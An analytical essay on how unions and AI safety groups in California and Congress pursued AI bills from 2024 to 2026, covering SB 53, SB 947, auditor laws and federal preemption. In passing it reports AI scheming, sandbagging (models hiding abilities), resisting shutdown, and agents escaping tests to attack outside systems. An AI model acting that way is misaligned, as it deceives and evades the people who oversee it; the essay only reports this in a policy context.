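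A public benefit of this kind puts no duty on employers, so they have little reason to fight the bill. In the example, it would be like a version of j that creates less than 3 units of opposition. CalCompute offered nothing specifically for union members, but a later bill could include a public benefit for them, such as funding for the union-run training programs that the AFL-CIO wants. Such benefits cost the state money, though, so the bill might be held on the suspense file.

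Bundling also means that an added benefit can be lost because of objections to the rest of the bill. In his veto message, Newsom objected to how SB 1047 selected and regulated large models, and the veto blocked the computing cluster along with the safety rules.

### One bill that names both dangers

Congress has a bill that puts catastrophic risk and harm to workers into the same definition. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy to estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers:

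- loss of control of an AI system;
- the risk that a hostile state or terrorist group will use it as a weapon;
- threats to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- "scheming", meaning that an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it;
- an attempt at any of these.

The duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 1047 also used. They would have to take part in the program and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights. They could not release a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing rules. The plan would have to assess whether the tested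 systems could threaten competition in labor markets. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill does not require notice of layoffs, provide retraining or create a duty to bargain. In the example's terms, s is substantial and j is close to zero, since workers would get only information. This may be why the senators could include labor so easily, because retailers and hospital chains have no reason to fight a definition that requires nothing of them.

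Even the information could be limited. The department's testers can try to find out whether a model hides its abilities or resists being shut down, but they can't tell from the model alone whether it will damage the labor market, because that depends on how many employers buy it and what they do with it. A developer could also argue that the "and" in the bill's wording requires an erosion of civil liberties, competition and labor markets together, though the senators presumably meant any one of the three.

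Both senators mentioned workers when they introduced the bill. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), the announcement from Senator Hawley's office, Hawley put "labor protections" next to national security and civil liberties, and Blumenthal spoke of threats to labor markets. The announcement quotes only the two senators, so it is unclear whether any union or safety group asked for the labor wording or supported the bill. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) still listed that referral as the latest action.

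A union that wanted more from the bill could ask the senators to require large employers to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. These reports would provide data for checking the testers' forecasts. The requirement would also be the bill's first clause to bind employers, so the union and any safety groups behind the bill would soon learn how much opposition it creates.

### Separate bills with mutual endorsement

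The camps can also keep separate bills and lobby for each other's, which avoids the fight over a common draft. Suppose a union endorsement adds one unit to the safety groups' strength, and a safety group endorsement adds one to the unions'. Safety groups can then pass s = 6.5 with a strength of 13, and unions can pass j = 2.33 with a strength of 7. Both get what an even split of the shared bill would have given them. Employers have less reason to join the developers, because the safety bill still doesn't bind them.

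The drawback of separate bills is that a governor can sign one and veto the other. The camp that already has its law may then lose interest in its partner's bill. Allies don't always do this, and several SAG-AFTRA leaders kept pressing for SB 1047 after Newsom had signed the union's replica bills. But their case is only a partial example of mutual support, because there is no record of the safety groups campaigning for the replica bills.

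California's unions and safety groups have mostly worked through separate bills since then. If they endorsed each other's bills, the committee analyses would list the same organizations as supporters of both sides' bills, but would not show whether they had agreed to this beforehand.

### Whether unlike allies help a bill

The joint strength of 20 in the example is based on the assumption that legislators take an unusual mix of supporters more seriously than a uniform one. Political scientists have tested this assumption on other subjects, but apparently not yet on AI.

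*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney, 2017) studies how groups that represent poor Americans, and have little money themselves, try to influence policy. In the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform, these groups worked with very different partners, which they chose issue by issue. The coalitions pooled different kinds of resources and gave policymakers information. AI safety groups and unions could help each other in a similar way, since safety groups have technical staff and unions have members. Phinney's evidence is mostly qualitative and centers on one policy area, so it is better for explaining how such coalitions work than for judging how much they achieve.

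*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017) looks for a measurable effect of broad interest-group support on congressional committees. Committee chairs can take up only a few bills and prefer ones that can pass. The paper argues that support from many industries and causes is a useful sign that a bill can pass, because together those groups can reach legislators from many districts.

He tested the argument on 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014, using public positions that the nonprofit Maplight collected from news stories, websites and letters to Congress. For each bill, he counted the different kinds of interest among its supporters and subtracted the number among its opponents. Three drug companies counted as one kind of interest, while a health insurer, a doctors' association and a consumer group counted as three. He then checked whether a committee held a session to amend the bill or sent it to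 the floor.

Lorenz compared bills whose supporters were one standard deviation less diverse than average with bills whose supporters were one standard deviation more diverse, a gap of about 18 kinds of interest. He reports that the more diverse support was associated with a 9.3 percent increase in the probability that a committee would take up the bill. He almost certainly means percentage points, because his estimates imply that the odds were about 1.8 times as high. In a similar comparison, having more supporting organizations was associated with a 10.8 percent decrease. The interests' campaign contributions had no clear association with whether a committee took up the bill.

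Recruiting one or two unions adds far fewer than eighteen kinds of interest to a safety group's coalition, so one union's support is unlikely to save a bill. For a bill that already has more supporters than opponents, Lorenz's estimates imply that adding an organization of a new kind raises the odds by about 2 percent, while adding one of a kind already on the list lowers them by about 1 percent. The classification he used separates some types of union, such as building trades and transportation unions, so a safety group would gain more from recruiting two different types of union than from recruiting two more safety groups.

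The association was clearest for bills from members of the majority party. Lorenz writes in *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* (LegBranch) that diverse support mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, since a bill then has to satisfy a wider range of people. Democrats have controlled California's legislature and governorship throughout this period, so a mixed coalition may matter less there than in Congress under divided government.

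California's own records look more encouraging at first. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) studied 1,914 Assembly bills on climate-related subjects from 2001 to 2020. They took the letters of support from lists in committee analyses, the same kind of lists that recorded the early union support for SB 1047. Their index combines the number of letter writers who don't lobby heavily with the variety of all the letter writers. Variety depends on how evenly the letters are spread across types of group, as well as on the number of types. If six of ten letters come from oil and gas companies and four other types of group send one each, the bill counts as having 2.5 types of supporter rather than five.

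As the index rose from 0 to 7, the predicted chance of getting through committee rose from about 52 to 84 percent. A score of 0 means that nobody wrote in support of the bill, so this increase combines the value of having any supporters with the value of having different kinds. That makes it hard to compare with Lorenz's result, which looks much smaller. Bills could also reach the same score with different numbers and mixes of supporters. One bill on energy efficiency scored about 7 with 51 supporters of mostly similar types, and a bill on small poultry farms did so with 23 more varied ones.

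The finding also applies less to large unions than to small organizations. Once ten or more major lobbying organizations had written in support of a bill, the diversity index no longer made a difference. Each letter from such an organization was associated with odds about 1.2 times as high, and a union federation that lobbies on many bills would probably belong in this group. Cohen and colleagues could not tell whether the letter writers had coordinated, but they suggest that close coordination may not be necessary. If so, unions and AI safety advocates could get much of the benefit of a coalition by endorsing each other's separate bills.

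Alliances between different kinds of organizations may remain useful after a law passes, when agencies write the detailed rules. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 proposed federal rules and found that agencies favored recommendations from coalitions of different types of organizations. Coalitions that were merely bipartisan, or that business groups dominated, had no such advantage.

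All these associations could partly reflect reverse causation, because organizations like to join bills that are going to succeed. For example, SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 late, so anyone who compared the final list of supporters with the Legislature's votes would wrongly credit the union with those votes. Lorenz tried to address this problem by controlling for the total number of groups active on each bill, the sponsor's party and whether the sponsor sat on the committee. He also argues that a bill doesn't become relevant to new industries just because it advances. His argument is reasonable for an industry with a direct stake, but less so for an ally who joins out of solidarity or to earn goodwill, as unions might on a frontier safety bill.

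Another problem with Lorenz's data is that Maplight chose bills that had moved forward or attracted news coverage. Committees reported about 21 percent of the bills in its collection but only 7 percent of all bills. Lorenz expects this to make his estimates too small. Even so, some bills may have been better written, and attracted both varied supporters and the chair's attention for that reason.

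The content of a bill may explain both. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz estimated the political position of 1,007 congressional bills and found that moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. A sponsor who softens a bill may win over new allies and a committee chair at the same time, and the allies will then seem to have persuaded the chair. In the worked example, the coalition would pass s = 5 and celebrate its broad support, although the safety groups could have passed s = 6 alone. None of these studies measures what the original supporters gave up to get a bill through, so a safety group would have to compare its first draft with the final text to see what it had conceded for the alliance.

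## Who got which laws in California in 2025 and 2026

California's unions and AI safety advocates mostly pursued separate bills after the veto of SB 1047, and both had won laws within two years. In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans, and vetoed SB 7, a union bill on software that manages workers. On September 9, 2026, he signed SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on outside AI auditors, and on September 30 he signed four union-backed laws on AI at work.

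### SB 53 and SB 7 in 2025

Senator Wiener built SB 53 on the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall only on those that also earn over $500 million a year. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), such a company has to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, meaning an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and follow that plan;
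- publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat;
- regularly send that office a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

SB 53 also protects these developers' employees when they report dangers, and revived the plan for a public computing cluster. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

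SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". An earlier version would have required a yearly outside audit, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), but the final one did not. Encode, another sponsor, said in CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. So this time the sponsors knew a good deal about what Newsom would accept before the bill reached him.

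Senator Jerry McNerney carried SB 7, the first "No Robo Bosses Act", for the California Federation of Labor Unions. The bill would have required employers to tell workers in advance that an automated decision system would be used on them and to keep an updated list of all such systems (California Legislature, *SB 7*, 2025). It would also have limited what employers could do with the systems' output. The bill passed the Assembly 45 to 17 and the Senate 28 to 9.

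In his veto message, quoted in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), Newsom accepted that these systems can harm workers. But he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because employers can use ratings to reward good work. He had also objected to the breadth of SB 1047. Both times he told the sponsors to aim at the harmful uses, and they returned with narrower proposals.

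### The laws of September 2026

SB 813 and AB 1405 set up a voluntary system of AI auditors, so developers can still choose to assess themselves. SB 813, which McNerney also carried, has the state's Government Operations Agency oversee "independent verification organizations". These organizations assess AI systems and models and must stay independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework".

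The four laws of September 30 apply to employers. SB 947, the new No Robo Bosses Act, bars them from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the system was the main basis for the decision, a person must investigate independently and find other evidence to support it, and the employer must tell the worker that it used the system. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce the law, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026).

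At a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), two lobbyists gave good examples of what the rule would change. Shane Gusman of the Teamsters described software that reports a driver as drowsy when he has only turned his head to watch someone who might step into the road. The driver then has to defend himself to his employer. Ashley Hoffman of the California Chamber of Commerce described a system that repeatedly flags a forklift driver for speeding. The driver slows down when a manager comes to watch, and the flags resume after the manager leaves. As she read the bill, the employer could not discipline the driver, because nobody could corroborate the system's reports. Both examples are plausible, and the bill clearly puts the risk of an error on the employer.

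SB 951 changes the notices that employers send before mass layoffs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) describes AB 1331 as a ban on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and AB 1883 as a ban on AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects their neural data.

SB 947 passes two of the three bootlegger tests much more easily than SB 1047 did. The federation sponsored it, and it protects members at work. The June version also offered something to unions as organizations, because employers and workers could opt out only through a union contract that expressly waived the law and provided its own protection against algorithmic management. An employer that wanted to opt out would therefore have had to bargain with a union.

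Newsom signed some of the strongest job protections the same month, in bills for single professions. Two of these bills went further than anything in the federation's own four laws. SB 928, which the California Faculty Association sponsored, prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI. AB 2148, which the California Federation of Teachers sponsored, requires public school employees and contractors to be people.

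### Who registered support for whose bills

The table uses the latest official lists of registered support and opposition for SB 53, SB 813 and SB 947.

| Bill and date of list | Sponsors | Unions in support | Safety groups in support | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring and June 2024 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Iron Workers in spring, SEIU California in June | Many, alongside small technology companies | Chamber of Progress and industry associations | Vetoed in 2024 |
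| SB 53, September 2025 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California, Iron Workers | More than a dozen, including the Future of Life Institute | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and six other business groups | Signed in 2025 |
| SB 7, 2025 | California Federation of Labor Unions | The sponsor, others unclear | Unclear | California Chamber of Commerce and other employer groups | Vetoed in 2025 |
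| SB 813, July 2026 | Fathom | None | Alliance for Secure AI, with Encode and Secure AI Project in support if amended | TechNet and a San Fernando Valley business group, with the California Chamber of Commerce opposed unless amended | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| SB 947, June 2026 | California Federation of Labor Unions | The sponsor and 21 other unions and labor councils | None | About 50 business groups, employers and local governments | Signed September 30, 2026 |

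Unions registered support for an AI safety bill, but no AI safety group is on the April or June list of supporters for SB 947, the unions' bill. Nobody from a safety group spoke for it at the April hearing either. It is unclear whether any safety group registered support for SB 7.

The unions gave SB 53 more support than they had given SB 1047 in 2024, when the state federation appeared only in a press release from that bill's sponsors. But only three of the 48 supporters listed for SB 53 were labor organizations, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses quotes none of them. SAG-AFTRA, the union that had campaigned hardest for SB 1047, is not on the list.

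No union took a position for or against SB 813 in either January or July 2026. The July version would have created a state commission, with a seat for someone representing workers' "legal and economic interests", and directed it to consult labor organizations, so unions had at least some reason to care. Perhaps they were busy with their own package of bills, or saw little in a voluntary audit of AI models that would help workers.

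The lists have errors and gaps, some of them large. The Teamsters co-sponsored SB 947 and testified for it, but the June list in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) omits them and the five other unions that Gusman spoke for in April, including the Machinists and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE. Anthropic publicly backed SB 53 but is not among its listed supporters. Staff summaries can also overstate support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* says "labor organizations" supported that bill, although the Iron Workers were the only union on the committee's list. A missing name therefore proves little about a single organization, but such errors are less likely to explain the absence of the whole safety movement from two lists and a hearing.

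Safety groups had reasons not to endorse SB 947. Doing so would have set a group with a handful of staff against hospitals, farmers, retailers, cities and school districts, almost none of which had opposed SB 53. Some of the groups' donors might also have disliked an endorsement. But the unions may never have asked for one, and the lists can't show which explanation is right.

Most of the organizations that worked on both kinds of bill worry about the power of technology companies. Oakland Privacy and Tech Oversight California registered support for both SB 53 and SB 947, as did TechEquity through two affiliated organizations. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy registered support for SB 53 and spoke in favor of SB 947. Dislike of large technology companies had also been the most common theme among the actors who backed SB 1047. These groups know both camps, so they would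 probably be the easiest way for a union lobbyist to reach a safety advocate.

The other apparent links are weaker. Gusman represents many clients, as union lobbyists in Sacramento often do, and the six he named in April were all unions. If he also lobbied for SAG-AFTRA on SB 1047, that would connect SAG-AFTRA to other unions but not to the safety groups.

McNerney carried SB 7, SB 947 and SB 813, so both camps depended on the same senator. He used similar language for both subjects, saying of SB 947 that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". But he kept the labor and safety bills separate, and they had different sponsors and almost entirely different supporters. A legislator interested in both subjects would have the same record even if the bills' sponsors had no alliance.

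The votes also don't show that Wiener backed SB 7 in exchange for the federation's support of SB 53. His vote for SB 7, the day after it passed the Assembly, would fit such a trade, but nearly every other Senate Democrat voted for it too.

### What the sponsors gave up

SB 951 lost most of what the unions had announced in February. The bill still required 90 days' notice when the Legislature amended it on May 14, according to Reed Smith's *What’s new in California’s response to AI workforce disruption* (2026). It would also have barred employers from discharging affected workers during those 90 days, according to the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026). Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, called the bill's coverage threshold "notably low". The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) reproduces, instead amends the state's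 existing law on mass layoffs.

| | Bill in spring 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before layoffs | 90 days | 60 days, as before |
| Layoffs covered | 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever is less | 50 or more workers within 30 days, at a site with at least 75 |
| AI's part in the layoffs | Whole or main cause | Whole cause or a substantial part of it |
| Workers' rights during the notice | No discharge, and a right to bid first for other jobs with the employer | Nothing new |
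| Employers that stop hiring because of AI | Notice to government | A state report on the subject by January 1, 2028 |
| Contents of the notice | That AI is displacing workers | Also which jobs and tasks AI is taking over, and what kind of system is doing it |

If a company with 200 workers replaced 30 of them with AI, the spring version would have required three months' notice. The signed law requires no notice in that case because the company is laying off fewer than 50 workers. If the company replaced 60 workers, it would have to give the same 60 days' notice as before, with more information in the letter.

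The remaining provisions are mainly a way to collect data. California's employment department has to publish summaries of the notices, with statewide totals every quarter. These could be useful to both unions and AI safety advocates, since nobody yet has good figures on how many layoffs AI causes. But employers decide for themselves whether AI played a substantial part in a layoff, and a company that fears bad publicity can usually cite another cause.

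It is unclear who insisted on the change. The state's labor agency was already reviewing the layoff law in May, and Reed Smith thought it might propose requiring employers to disclose whether AI had played a role. The signed law is much closer to that idea than to the unions' original proposal, which suggests that the administration had a lot of influence on it.

AB 1331 was also narrowed. The 2025 version would have barred employers from monitoring workers in off-duty areas, including their homes and vehicles, but the federation describes the signed law as being about bathrooms. Other bills on workplace technology never left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. One of them, AB 1898, would have required written notice when an employer used an AI tool to help make decisions about workers or to watch them. Newsom had objected most to the same requirement in SB 7.

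SB 813 changed even more than SB 951, but mostly to the disadvantage of developers. It originally would have given developers a legal defense if a private body had certified their systems. The fiscal note in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) still refers to a "rebuttable presumption", a fact that a court assumes until the other side disproves it. Someone injured by a certified system would therefore have started the lawsuit at a disadvantage. The note seems to be left over from an earlier version, because the January summary of the bill contains no such rule.

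Even without the legal defense, SB 813 had few supporters in January. Only 21 individuals joined its sponsor, the AI policy organization Fathom, in supporting it. Consumer lawyers, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, TechEquity and the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed it, as did TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce. At that stage the bill still allowed the verification organizations to adopt regulations themselves, which may have bothered groups that distrust the industry.

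By July, McNerney had agreed that a public commission would write the standards and private auditors would apply them. The July amendments also stated that an audit was "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer or an injured person could show a jury an audit that helped their case. None of the consumer and civil liberties groups that opposed the bill in January were still listed as opponents in July, and Oakland Privacy had joined the supporters.

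One of the July changes was a small, probably unintended favor from a safety group to labor. Encode withheld full support because the governor would appoint too many of the commissioners, and it asked that the Legislature choose some of them. McNerney agreed, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the appointment of the workers' representative from the governor to the Senate Rules Committee. Unions lobby senators every year, so they would presumably have had more say in that choice. However, the seat may have been dropped before the bill was signed. McNerney's summary of the signed law mentions working groups under the Government Operations Agency but neither a commission nor a legal defense for developers.

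The safety groups have not yet won mandatory audits, which SB 1047 and an early version of SB 53 would have required. In July 2026 California still had no law requiring an independent audit of an AI system, and the September laws let companies decide whether to have one.

### Developers and employers as opponents

The largest AI developers were easier to satisfy than the state's employers. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the final votes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED in *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the law would make companies disclose how they test for catastrophic risk, which "Anthropic actually already does". A company that already publishes such tests gains when its rivals have to do the same. This lends some support to Andreessen's suspicions, though the smaller companies he wanted to protect are exempt from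 most of SB 53.

In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier models by outside experts and for the government to have the power to block a release. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the July list of supporters for SB 813 in California, though they may have supported it later or in private. Their clearest public support was for a stricter bill in Illinois, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year.

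Trade associations took a harder line than the two developers. The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups had objected to AB 1405, saying that the market for AI auditors was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. The Assembly committee's staff accepted this as a fair explanation of why earlier audit bills had failed. McNerney's bill would provide standards, but TechNet opposed it too, arguing that each state would end up with its own best practices. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about every industry that uses AI.

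Eight organizations opposed SB 53 in its final weeks, and three either opposed SB 813 in July or wanted it amended first. SB 947 had about 50 opponents in June. Webster (2025) reported that the Chamber of Commerce had already put SB 947's predecessor, SB 7, on a list of "Cost Driver" bills. McNerney also included public employers, which drew opposition from counties, cities and school administrators who don't object to AI safety rules. These lists are consistent with the assumption, used in the invented example of a shared bill, that a unit of job protection creates more opposition than a unit of safety rules.

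The compliance burdens explain much of the difference. SB 53 requires a few companies to provide documents they mostly produce anyway, while SB 947 applies to every workplace in California where employers use software to help discipline workers. The California Manufacturers and Technology Association wrote that large factories use such systems for routine matters like attendance, and that investigating each case would slow managers down a great deal. The association was presumably right about the delay, which the unions wanted.

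AI developers have little reason to care how a hospital uses scheduling software, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among SB 947's 50 listed opponents. For safety groups, the best argument for having kept the bills separate is probably that if they had attached SB 53's rules to a workplace bill, they would have faced those opponents in exchange for union support they got anyway.

### Why Newsom signed the unions' bills

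The Legislature passed a No Robo Bosses Act in both years, but Newsom changed his decision. SB 947 passed the Assembly 53 to 14, slightly better than SB 7 did, and the Senate 28 to 10, about the same as SB 7.

Only some of the narrower drafting in SB 947 can explain the different outcome. McNerney first brought the bill back in a form broader than SB 7 in several ways. The March 2026 version would have required employers to investigate whenever a system merely helped with a decision, let workers sue, and restored a ban on predicting workers' behavior. In April McNerney agreed to limit the investigations to decisions that relied primarily on a system, and the Legislature later removed the right to sue. But according to the employers' lobbyists, SB 7 already had both of those limits when Newsom vetoed it, so the concessions only brought SB 947 back in line with SB 7 on those points.

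The more important change was dropping the advance notice and the list of systems. SB 7 would have made employers notify workers about a system in advance. SB 947 requires notice only after a system has led to someone's dismissal or discipline, which answers Newsom's main objection almost exactly. It is less clear whether the bill answers his objection to the limits on customer ratings. In June it still banned using the ratings as the main input, but McNerney's summary of the final version doesn't mention the ban.

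The unions also gave Newsom a political reason to sign. Gonzalez and Shuler held their February news conference near the Capitol with union leaders from Iowa, Georgia, North Carolina and Nevada, states that tend to matter to presidential candidates. Gonzalez said Newsom couldn't wait out his term and expect to avoid questions about AI and technology billionaires. In a joint letter, the leaders told him the fight went beyond "devastating job losses and new forms of union busting". In response, his spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that no governor had done more to regulate AI in a way that protects workers "without killing jobs or innovation".

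Newsom had the same ambitions in 2025, when he vetoed SB 7, so ambition alone can't explain the change. The unions' threat was new, and he was also nearing the end of his term. September 30 was his last day to sign or veto bills before leaving office in January, so another veto would have been his last decision on AI at work. He signed the bills at an hour-long event with reporters, where he criticized President Trump for failing to pass federal rules. Trump had announced a voluntary accord with technology executives the day before. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports that he would not say when he would decide about running in 2028. These facts are consistent with a governor who wanted union voters to notice, but they don't show that he would have vetoed the bills without the campaign.

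The summer's incidents, in which AI agents got out of tests and attacked outside systems, matter more for the auditing laws than for the workplace laws, because an escaped agent has no bearing on whether a warehouse should let software fire people. McNerney cited the incidents, at least indirectly, when Newsom signed SB 813, saying that "just this week" people had learned of "real threats to humanity" from AI. The incidents may still have made it riskier for any politician to look unconcerned about AI. If so, the unions gained from fears that safety advocates had spent years raising, without either group having to arrange it.

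Political pressure seems to best explain why Newsom wanted to sign something for workers, while drafting seems to best explain why he could sign these bills. SB 951 is the strongest evidence that pressure had limits. The federation presented it in February as a guarantee of 90 days' warning, but seven months of campaigning didn't save any of the extra days. Gonzalez had also said in February that unions would never get guardrails "by working with bosses who want no guardrails". In April, employers' lobbyists asked McNerney to take the right to sue out of the No Robo Bosses Act, and by September the federation was celebrating a version without it.

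## Congress and other states: shared opposition to preemption

California's unions and safety groups could work on separate bills because the state was free to pass both. A broad ban by Congress on state AI laws would remove that freedom and void both SB 53, which binds developers, and SB 947, which binds employers.

Unions and AI safety groups can oppose a federal ban on state AI laws without agreeing on what those laws should contain. Each side only has to prefer the laws it has, and its chance of passing more, to the ban. If a union lobbyist wins a vote against the ban, that vote also protects the safety groups' laws, and nobody has to add a clause in return. On a shared bill, safety rules take up political influence that could have gone to job protection.

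Shared opposition to preemption works only while a federal ban on state AI laws threatens both unions and safety groups, as the first version did in 2025. By the summer of 2026, the leading bill in Congress threatened mainly the laws that safety groups supported, and it offered those groups federal rules in return. Some of the bill's likely opponents were praising it.

### The ten-year moratorium of 2025

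In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act", their tax and spending bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing rules on AI or automated decision systems. The House later exempted state rules that carry criminal penalties. Jody Calemine, the AFL-CIO's chief lobbyist, objected in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI* that a state would then have to make every AI problem a crime, and that ordinary people would have no rights they could enforce themselves.

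On June 18, the AFL-CIO (2025) and 32 other union bodies wrote to the Senate. The signers included unions of actors, nurses, teachers, mine workers and several building trades, but no safety group. The electrical workers' union signed, although its president had welcomed AI as a chance to grow. No frontier safety bill has attracted a comparable range of unions. The signers' examples came from members' jobs, such as secret algorithms that assign patients to nurses and employers that monitor warehouse workers in bathrooms. They came closest to a safety argument when they wrote that nobody could predict what AI would be able to do in ten years.

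Developers and employers, who had mostly fought different bills in California, also united behind the moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* includes Google, Meta, and Marc Andreessen and his venture firm, along with the National Association of Manufacturers, the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Such a large margin is weak evidence of how much influence unions or safety groups had, since the majority included many senators whom neither could have persuaded.

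That fall, supporters of preemption tried to put it in the annual defense bill. In a letter to the House on November 20, the AFL-CIO (2025) used more safety language. Shuler quoted a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. She still based her case on workers and didn't mention weapons or loss of control. Congress left preemption out of the defense bill in December.

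### From the executive order to the House bills

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

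On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state rules. Union leaders objected, but one group of unions wanted part of the proposal. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) reports that the plan called for a federal law against unauthorized digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness but left out workplace safety and discrimination. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, was in contract talks and declined to comment. There is no sign that it softened its opposition to preemption in exchange, but the offer shows how the White House might divide unions.

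Weingarten told Bloomberg Government that unions need state laws because only about 10 percent of American workers have a union, and without a law "you're doing it contract by contract, court by court".

The executive order may have had some effect before any judge ruled on its legal theory. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement. Colorado's legislators may also have had their own reasons for the change.

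Congress returned to the subject in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.

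On paper, that distinction divided unions and AI safety advocates. Laws like SB 947 regulate use, so they would have survived preemption, whereas Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law, but the sponsor's description is probably more reliable.

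Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves state rules for companies and people who use AI. On November 19, Trahan outlined a further change, which she calls "floor preemption", that would let stricter state laws stand.

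| Proposal | State frontier safety laws | State laws on AI at work | What the states or the public would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Open to federal lawsuits | Open to federal lawsuits | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Replaced for three years | Spared if they regulate only use | Federal safety rules, workforce research and training |
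| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties in three areas, with no end date | Spared | Federal safety rules |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Stricter ones survive | Apparently spared | Stronger federal safety rules |

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so they will control the bill from January 2027. By early December, Trahan had not released the new text, and Obernolte had not agreed to it. She may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She would then have to get the bill past President Trump with less Republican support.

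Technology companies would gain much less from a floor. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, said at a December 1 debate that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not". A floor wouldn't provide one, because companies would still have to follow stricter state laws as well as the federal law.

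### What each camp asks Congress to do

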